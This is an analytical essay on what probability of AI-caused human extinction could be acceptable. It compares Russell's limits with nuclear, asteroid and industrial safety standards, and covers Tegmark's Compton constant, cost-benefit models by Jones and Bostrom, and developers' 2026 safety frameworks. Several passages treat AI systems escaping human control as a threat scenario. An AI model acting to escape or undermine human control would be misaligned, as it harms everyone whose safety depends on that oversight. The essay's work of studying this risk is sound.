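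In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a late 2025 newspaper interview by Whitworth, he argued that if people think a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

Russell gave only the looser figure in pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him saying the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The judge later barred him from discussing extinction before the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

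Extinction needs less definition than "catastrophe" because its severity is fixed, but the scope of the limit still matters. Russell doesn't specify whether the limit covers one developer or all of them. A total for all AI makes the most sense, since extinction can happen only once.

### The comparison with meltdowns

Russell's figure for a meltdown, 1 in 10 million per year, is much stricter than the targets regulators use. The US figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times higher. It is unclear whether Russell's figure applies to one reactor or to all of them. If it applies to each of the world's roughly 400 reactors, the combined chance is about 1 in 25,000 per year.

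He also seems to use different meltdown figures on different occasions. In January 2026 he told a conference in Munich, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*, that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown, ten times his earlier figure. The limit for extinction stayed at 1 in 100 million. If he had derived it from the meltdown figure, it should have changed too.

The weakest part of Russell's argument is how it gets from a limit for meltdowns to a limit for extinction. Russell makes the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter without explaining the factor. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a factor of 10 would give equal expected deaths only if a meltdown killed 820 million people, and a factor of 100 only if it killed 82 million. If a bad meltdown instead kills 1,000 people and its limit is 1 in 10 million, equal expected deaths would require an extinction limit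 of about 1 in 80 trillion.

The argument works better for setting a ceiling. Extinction is worse than a meltdown, so the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower than the chance of a meltdown that people accept. With the actual US core damage figure, that puts the limit below 1 in 10,000 per year. This conclusion is much weaker than Russell's, but it would still rule out a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which is 100 times that ceiling.

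### The comparison with asteroids

In his testimony, Russell justified the limit differently, saying that people need confidence that the risk from AI is comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. This justification fits his numbers much better. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for some chance that humanity would survive, Kent puts the extinction risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year, the same range as Russell's.

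Kent was writing about particle colliders. Some people had worried that experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and two groups of physicists also calculated upper bounds on the risk, based on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon or large numbers of stars. Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk.

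Kent finds the test unconvincing. Everyone alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. He also notes that the risk from asteroids is avoidable, because people could learn to deflect them. If they did, the asteroid test would require a stricter limit on AI, even though AI had not changed.

These are good objections to allowing an AI risk just because it is no higher than the asteroid risk. The asteroid risk may still be useful as a minimum standard, because anyone who would refuse an AI risk that high would also refuse a higher one. Russell's stricter figure, 1 in a billion per year, meets that standard anywhere in Kent's range, since adding it to the extinction risk from large asteroids would at most double the total. Adding his looser figure, 1 in 100 million per year, would at least double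 the total and could multiply it by 11. Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

### How far the estimates exceed the limit

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The interview gives three executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% from Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. No time period is given for any of them. Dividing these estimates by Russell's limits gives a factor of 10 million to 250 million, far more than he claimed. In Munich he compared a risk of 1 in 10 with a limit of 1 in 100 million, which Koch reports as "a factor of 10m".

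That division compares a total risk with a yearly limit, so it is right only if the whole risk falls within one year. To convert a total probability P over T years into a constant yearly risk, the formula is

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The table applies it to several estimates. Two of them came with a period, and the periods for the rest are assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Gowers mentions a 30% chance within five years, which he doesn't endorse but says is not an extreme position in some circles.

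| Total risk | Period | Yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74 years | 0.04% | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1.05 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.0% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 30% | 5 years | 6.9% | 6.9 million | 69 million |

Russell's "100,000 to a million" almost exactly matches a 10% risk spread over a century. He may have assumed something like that, though he doesn't say so in the interview. If the period is shorter, he understated the gap.

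But not all of the executives' estimates concern extinction. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei gave 10% to 25% as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", counting both failures of the AI and misuse by people, organisations and states. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. If one in ten such catastrophes led to extinction, the multiples for the executives' estimates would be a tenth as large.

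The estimates are also about AI systems that developers may build in future, so they don't show that today's systems are a million times too dangerous. The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant. If it depends on the arrival of AI far more capable than people, most of it may fall within a few years, when the multiple would be much higher than the average.

None of these corrections brings the usual estimates close to the limit. Over a century, a limit of 1 in 100 million per year allows a total risk of about one in a million. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists an estimate below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger. A risk of 0.01% over a century would still be 100 times too high, so even someone nearly as sceptical as LeCun could think that AI exceeds Russell's limit.

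Nobody has measured these probabilities, and Russell doesn't treat them as measurements. When a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He also said he didn't know where the widely quoted figures came from. His point in the testimony was that nothing the executives and experts have said gives any reason to believe the risk is near 1 in 100 million.

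This makes the burden of proof more important than the multiple. In Munich, Russell argued that developers should have to show, before deploying a product, that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold. A month later he asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, as quoted in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. If the risk can't be reliably estimated, no developer can pass such a test, and the limit works as a ban until someone finds a way to build AI whose safety can be shown. Russell thinks that this is possible but that the industry isn't working towards it.

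### Expected deaths

At a population of 8.2 billion, a limit of 1 in 100 million per year allows 82 expected deaths a year, and 1 in a billion allows about eight. Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

Whether 82 is a lot depends on the comparison. For one person, the chance of dying in an extinction is the same as the chance of the extinction itself. As an individual risk, then, 1 in 100 million per year is very strict. It is 100 times lower than the level UK regulators call "broadly acceptable", and most people would never think about a risk that small. As a societal risk it is lax, because it applies to everyone at once. The loosest limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found for accidents killing 1,000 people,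 10⁻⁴ per year, allows only 0.1 expected deaths. To extend it to 8.2 billion deaths while keeping expected deaths constant, divide:

0.1 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 80 billion per year

Russell's limits are 820 and 82 times looser than the one a regulator would get by extending the British limit for industrial accidents. He presents his limits as demanding, and they are compared with the executives' estimates.

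Kent arrived at even lower numbers. One of the two groups of physicists calculated that the risk of the Brookhaven collider quickly destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its ten-year life, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". With the 6 billion people then alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the experiment clearly would not have gone ahead if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people.

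Kent then looked at UK policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 10⁻⁶ per year. About five people might be at risk, so the policy allowed around five expected deaths per million years. Extinction would kill 6 billion people, so allowing the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent concluded that an acceptable risk of extinction should be well below that.

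The calculation has two weaknesses. The same policy set an upper limit of 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁶ was the level at which operators could stop making improvements. Kent's figure is therefore closer to a "broadly acceptable" level than to a maximum, and using the upper limit would make it ten times looser. The policy also applied to a single waste site, but society tolerates many such sites at once.

| Basis for the limit | Extinction risk per year | Expected deaths per year |
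|---|---|---|
| Russell, looser figure | 10⁻⁸ | 82 |
| Russell, stricter figure | 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 deaths, slope −1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Kent, from radioactive waste policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 deaths, slope −2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last column counts only people alive today.

### Why equal expected deaths may be too lax

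A rule that keeps expected deaths constant treats one extinction as equal to 8.2 million accidents that kill 1,000 people each. There are several reasons to think extinction is worse.

Kent's first argument is risk aversion. Economists usually assume that one large loss is worse for society than the same total loss spread over many small ones, which is why people buy insurance even though it costs them money on average. If that applies to deaths, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people. The Dutch limit includes this aversion because its slope is −2, while the British limit, with a slope of −1, does not.

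Counting the people who would have lived later changes the result more. Kent supposes that humanity could survive for another billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living 100 years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people it would kill directly. Including these lives lowers his limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²². On the same assumptions, Russell's looser limit would allow an expected loss of a billion lives every year.

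Whether to count future lives is a question about values. Kent asked whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet remained habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes gives great weight to the future. He doubted that enough people had debated the question for anyone to know the majority view.

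Expected deaths are also a more natural measure for accidents that recur than for extinction. In a country with hundreds of chemical plants, deaths from accidents will roughly match the expected average over a few centuries, but nobody can observe an average for extinction or tighten the limit afterwards. A regulator therefore has reason to set a larger safety margin for extinction than would be justified for a chemical plant.

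One objection to all these calculations is that they leave out benefits. Kent partly accepts this, suggesting that even a small chance of a discovery that saves many future lives could offset a very small chance of catastrophe, so his strictest figures might be too strict. Economic models that weigh growth and longer lives against extinction give far higher tolerances than Russell's.

But the benefits don't determine who may accept the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two of the passenger's relatives. The passenger would refuse, but the driver did ask. Russell also objects that AI developers are risking everyone's lives without asking.

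### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people. He and his students named this probability the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The name refers to Arthur Compton, one of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb, and to the fear that the bomb's first test in July 1945 would ignite the atmosphere.

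The sources disagree about Compton's number:

- Engels and colleagues give it as less than 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.
- Kent gives it as slightly less than 3 in a million, citing Compton's 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck.
- A news article preserved as News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* cites the same interview but gives slightly less than one in three million.

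The highest of these is 90 times the lowest.

Probably no one calculated a probability. Scientists at Los Alamos studied the problem, and a report by Konopinski and two colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain a fusion reaction. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and recommended further work. According to Kent, however, the report contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work, about Compton's figure. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

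In Buck's account, Compton used 3 in a million as a limit and had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was higher. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A single test at that limit would also have used up 300 years of Russell's looser allowance, although Compton was weighing the risk against the Allied war effort.

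Tegmark asks companies only to estimate the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues mention the US core damage figure as a reason to quantify AI risk, but they don't propose an acceptable value for the constant. Tegmark's own estimate is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations*. He hopes that if several companies agree on how to calculate the constant, the results will create political pressure for safety measures. Alarming estimates could create that pressure without a limit, but a company that published an estimate of 2% could go ahead without breaking any rule.

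The constant also measures something different from Russell's limit. Losing control need not mean extinction, so comparing the two requires an estimate of how often one leads to the other. And the constant is the risk from one attempt to control a superintelligent system, whereas Russell's limit is per year. Engels and colleagues show how the risk accumulates if such attempts recur. If each has a probability p of failing permanently and a new one begins every τ years, the chance of still being in control after t years is

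(1 − p)^(t/τ)

With one attempt a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, humanity would have an even chance of losing control within about seven years. Reaching an even chance would take 69 years if the chance of failure were 1%, and 69 million years if it were 1 in 100 million. A regulator could reduce the yearly risk by making each attempt safer or by allowing fewer attempts.

In the collider debate, the physicists who calculated the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years made a mistake about accumulated risk. They added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that if the true risk were at the bound, the collider would probably destroy the Earth in that time.

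### Safety limits in other industries

A survey of safety standards posted on an online forum lists numeric limits for buildings, bridges, dams, cars, aircraft, rockets, nuclear plants and carcinogens, mostly from the United States. Its author argues that these standards require very high probabilities of safety even though far less is at stake than human extinction. The author concludes that anyone risking everyone's lives, with no second chance, should accept considerably less risk than the engineers of a skyscraper do.

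The survey includes the US standard for bridges, which sets a target chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 over a typical 75-year life, or 1 in 320,000 per year. Russell's looser limit for extinction comes to 1 in 1.3 million over the same 75 years, only about 300 times stricter than the target for one bridge. The survey also includes the Citicorp Center in New York, a skyscraper with an estimated 1 in 16 chance of collapsing each year, which was plainly unacceptable. A 30% chance of extinction within five years is a slightly higher yearly risk than the Citicorp Center's.

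The author doesn't propose a number for extinction and is wary of regulators setting one. Among other things, the survey warns against regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities" backed up by clever experiments. The author prefers abundant caution to perfectly calibrated estimates, and wants developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. How much that would require depends on how much harm delay would do. The author thinks it would do little, because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert.

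The worry about fake probabilities is serious for a limit as low as Russell's. Suppose a company argues that its system has a 1 in a billion chance per year of causing extinction, and reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a fundamental mistake. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times Russell's looser limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so a more impressive calculation of the 1 in a billion figure would hardly change it.

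## Limits calculated by weighing AI's benefits against its risks

Russell's limit doesn't depend on AI's possible benefits. Some economists and philosophers instead calculate the highest risk of extinction worth taking to get those benefits. Their answers range from about 1 in 700,000 to any risk short of certain extinction. The answers vary mostly because of different assumptions about how much extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already well off and whether AI would make lives longer.

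### Jones's model

The best-known calculation is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones imagines a planner who wants total future wellbeing to be as high as possible and has to decide, once and for all, whether to adopt advanced AI. If it goes well, the economy grows much faster. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. The planner should adopt AI if the probability of extinction is below

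δ* = 1 − W₀ ÷ W_AI

Here δ* is the highest tolerable probability of extinction, W₀ is total future wellbeing without AI, and W_AI is the total with AI if everyone survives. Being dead counts as zero wellbeing. For example, if AI would double total wellbeing, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a maximum. To set the scale, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's annual consumption.

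When γ = 2, wellbeing on Jones's scale is 6 per year today and can never exceed 7. The planner discounts the future at 2% per year (1% for caring less about later years, after allowing for births, and 1% for the yearly chance of dying). At that rate, the total value of a constant yearly amount is 50 times that amount.

- An AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would give 7 per year, or 350 in total.
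- Without AI, consumption grows by 2% per year. Wellbeing starts 1 short of the maximum and the shortfall shrinks by 2% per year, so it adds up to 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The total is 350 − 25 = 325.
- The highest risk worth taking is 1 − 325 ÷ 350, or 7.1%.

So even infinite wealth justifies only a 1 in 14 risk of extinction, because ordinary growth would bring people most of the way to the maximum anyway. The table gives Jones's results for this and other cases. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model.

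| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that economists often use values above 1.

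Longer lives matter so much because extra wealth can only raise the value of a year of life from 6 towards the maximum of 7, while an extra year adds another 6 or 7. In the worked example, halving the death rate cuts the discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the present value of a constant yearly amount from 50 to 67 times that amount. If AI did only this and left growth at 2%, the planner would still accept a risk of about 26%. Nearly all of the 29% in the table therefore comes from the assumption that AI halves the death rate.

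Jones also has a simpler model in which AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the planner goes ahead. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so the planner shuts the AI down at once. With the 1% risk, the planner stops when people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten times a year's consumption. That takes 40 years if γ is 1, by which time the total risk is 33%, but only 4.5 years if γ is 2, with a total risk of 4%. Jones says the 1% and 2% are "completely made up".

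### A much stricter answer from a similar model

*The Economics of p(doom)* applies much the same test and can give far lower numbers. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, its planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table's 0.0028 is a probability, not a percentage.)

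The last figure is thousands of times stricter than Jones's for the same γ. Faster growth and a different discount rate can't explain this, since Jones's planner accepts 7.1% even for infinite wealth. The two models differ in how good they assume life already is. In Jones's model with γ = 2, life is worth living for anyone who consumes more than a seventh of the current US average. The table in *The Economics of p(doom)* implies a threshold of about one 47,000th of current consumption. With a threshold that low, people today are so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that more wealth would add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Nobody behaves as if that were true, so 1 in 87,000 is probably much stricter than this method should give. The limit can depend heavily on an assumption that few readers would notice.

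In the same paper, with γ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction about 196 years after an AI takeover in return for the growth until then. This is because the planner discounts wellbeing at 3% per year, which makes wellbeing two centuries away worth less than 0.3% of wellbeing today.

### Waiting for a lower risk

Jones's planner must either have AI now or never have it. A real planner could wait while researchers made it safer, and Jones acknowledges that this might be better. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. A 2025 correction fixed an error in the code, and the corrected results show that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

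*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is mainly about how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die without it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

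Those figures also assume a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. A year's delay costs people about a 2.4% chance of dying from something that superintelligence would have prevented, so waiting is worthwhile as long as it takes more than that off the risk. Bostrom's formula gives these limits for an immediate launch:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Highest risk at which to launch immediately |
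|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

The option of waiting can therefore make the limit nearly 100 times stricter, even for someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today. This is a strong objection to treating the 97%, or Jones's 29%, as an acceptable risk, because those risks are worth taking only if nobody can reduce them.

Bostrom replies that long delays are rarely worth it, because a short wait is enough if safety research goes quickly, and waiting achieves little if it goes slowly. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test that system, and favours a pause of months or a few years at that point. A badly designed pause could also push development towards less careful countries, or become permanent. These are reasons to be careful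 about how to pause, but they don't raise the level of risk worth taking when a good pause is possible.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much value an AI company's customers would lose if the company delayed developing more capable AI. Gan considers an example limit from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of 1% existential risk per company per month. That is about 11% per year, or 11 million times Russell's looser figure. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and develops more capable AI afterwards, the chance falls to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

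Gan doesn't convert risk into money, but Jones's figures allow a rough comparison. If the loss were 13% of consumption for five years, it would equal about eight months' consumption. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 years' consumption, so a 67-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death would be worth about 120 years' consumption. The delay would be worth it even if only one loss of control in 100 killed everyone. However, the scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

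### Future generations

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Including them could reverse the result. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Jones's planner counts future people but discounts their wellbeing. With less discounting, the tolerable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (at γ = 2), and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, however, less discounting raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This result again assumes that AI must be adopted now or never. Future generations could have the longer lives without the 91% risk if their ancestors waited for a safer system.

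Other dangers to humanity are a reason not to delay deploying AGI forever. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and adopting that view would lower the limit. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason for it in *The Paradox of Doom*: extinction leaves no descendants, whereas people who die in other circumstances can leave children behind.

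Governments may not want to rely on calculations that give full weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that such calculations would require extreme sacrifices from people today, which a democratic government can't demand. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the paper's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending could eliminate half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year if future generations are given no weight, and 29.5% if they count for as much as a second population of today's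 size. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

This model assumes that AI will be developed regardless, so it sets no maximum risk. It works more like the rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and in the main example the best level of spending leaves a risk of 0.67%. A company could meet the same standard with a much higher risk if nobody knew how to reduce it, so the calculation can't replace a limit on residual risk.

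### People who gain nothing

A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing can expose some people to a risk for the benefit of others. Jones's formula gives a limit of zero for anyone who would not become richer or live longer, because W₀ then equals W_AI.

People who do gain would also choose different limits. In Jones's simpler model with γ at 2, if AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, someone who consumes half the US average should initially accept a risk of up to 4% per year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 0.8%. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. This is a serious argument against letting comfortable people decide for everyone, but it holds only if poor people receive their share of the benefits, and neither model explains how they would.

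HSE avoids part of this problem by setting a maximum for each person's risk before it considers benefits. Another approach is to require people's consent even when the calculation is favourable. Tens of thousands of people signed a late 2025 statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus on its safety.

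The models don't measure whether people consent to the risk. In an August 2025 talk, Jones asked what risk of killing everyone a person would take for 10% growth, perhaps 1% or 10%, and called this "the Oppenheimer Question". He answers it with the formula, using values of γ that economists usually estimate from choices such as how much people save. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that attitudes to extinction may be quite different. It also predicts that a few political leaders or company heads will make the decision, and that they may be unusually willing to gamble.

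### Why the results are so far from nuclear limits

Jones's limit of 4.9%, which assumes that AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, is nearly five million times Russell's looser limit if the whole risk falls within one year. If the risk is spread over a century, the annual risk is still 50,000 times Russell's limit.

Cost-benefit analysis can also give stricter limits. Suppose that nuclear power raised everyone's consumption by 0.1% (an invented figure). If a life is worth 180 years' consumption, people should accept a risk of death of up to 1 in 180,000 per year in return. That is between HSE's two levels for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

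AI gets a much higher limit partly because its assumed benefits are enormous and include a lower death rate from other causes. The NRC allows a reactor to add 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face, and the reactor does nothing to reduce those risks. Jones and Bostrom assume that AI could remove much of the existing risk of death, so they can weigh the danger from AI against the deaths it would prevent.

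The other main reason is that the two methods treat the number of people at risk differently. A limit line with a slope of −1 is 8.2 million times stricter for an accident that kills everyone than for one that kills 1,000 people. In Jones's model, the size of the population cancels out because everyone who might die also stands to gain, so the planner would accept the same 4.9% risk for a village of 100 people as for the whole world.

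## How AI developers have responded

As of December 2026, no major AI developer appears to have published a limit on the probability of a catastrophe or on expected harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all published or revised safety frameworks in 2026. Four of them promise to keep risk "acceptable" without giving a figure, and Anthropic has dropped a similar promise. xAI had two numeric limits on its models' answers to test questions, but removed them in June 2026.

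### "Acceptable" risk

The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the framework xAI (2026) adopted in June.

| Developer | Condition for going ahead | Harm in question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become "significantly more likely" (a recommendation to the whole industry) | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
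| OpenAI | Risks remain "within acceptable levels" | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Google | Safeguards have brought the risk to "an acceptable level" | "severe harm" |
| Meta | With safeguards, the model is no riskier than one that could not "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects |
| xAI | Risks are "determined to be acceptable" | "severe or systemic harm" |

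OpenAI comes closest to a numeric limit, because it estimates both the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it doesn't publish a maximum acceptable probability, and it defines its risk tiers by what a model can do. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail.

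In practice, OpenAI still makes important decisions based on capability alone. OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August it applied that framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It reached this conclusion within days, based on tests and expert assessments.

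Google automatically treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the framework's capability thresholds. If a model does reach a threshold for misuse, Google accepts the residual risk when it judges that safeguards have reduced that risk to an acceptable level, which is circular. It lists the factors it considers, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how frequent and severe similar events have been. It does not say how it weighs them, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

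Meta calls its three levels "risk thresholds", but none of them includes a probability. A model is at the "high" level if its deployment "could substantially contribute" to one of Meta's catastrophe scenarios, and "could" covers a chance of 1 in 10 as well as 1 in a million.

Meta assumes that a loss of control over AI would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, rather than estimating how often it would. In a risk model, this amounts to setting the probability of that step to 100%, so a limit on catastrophe becomes a limit on loss of control. This is a cautious way to handle a step that nobody can estimate, but a developer could not do it for every uncertain step, because almost any capable model would then exceed almost any limit.

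Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 after concluding, in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), that its safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels". Readers can't tell from this statement whether Meta met their own standard for acceptable risk, which might be a yearly risk of 1% for one reader and 1 in a million for another.

### Anthropic's change of approach

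Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It never gave a number for the acceptable level, and the IAPS researchers had criticised its first framework as too vague. But the commitment was to limit absolute risk, whatever competitors did.

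Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

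The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't specify whether this means a relative or an absolute increase. In the invented example in the section on GovAI, a model that solved practical laboratory problems raised the yearly frequency of biological attacks from 2 in 10,000 to 3.7 in 10,000, which is a relative increase of 85% but an absolute increase of less than 0.02 percentage points.

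Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. As long as it kept a significant lead, it would then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic.

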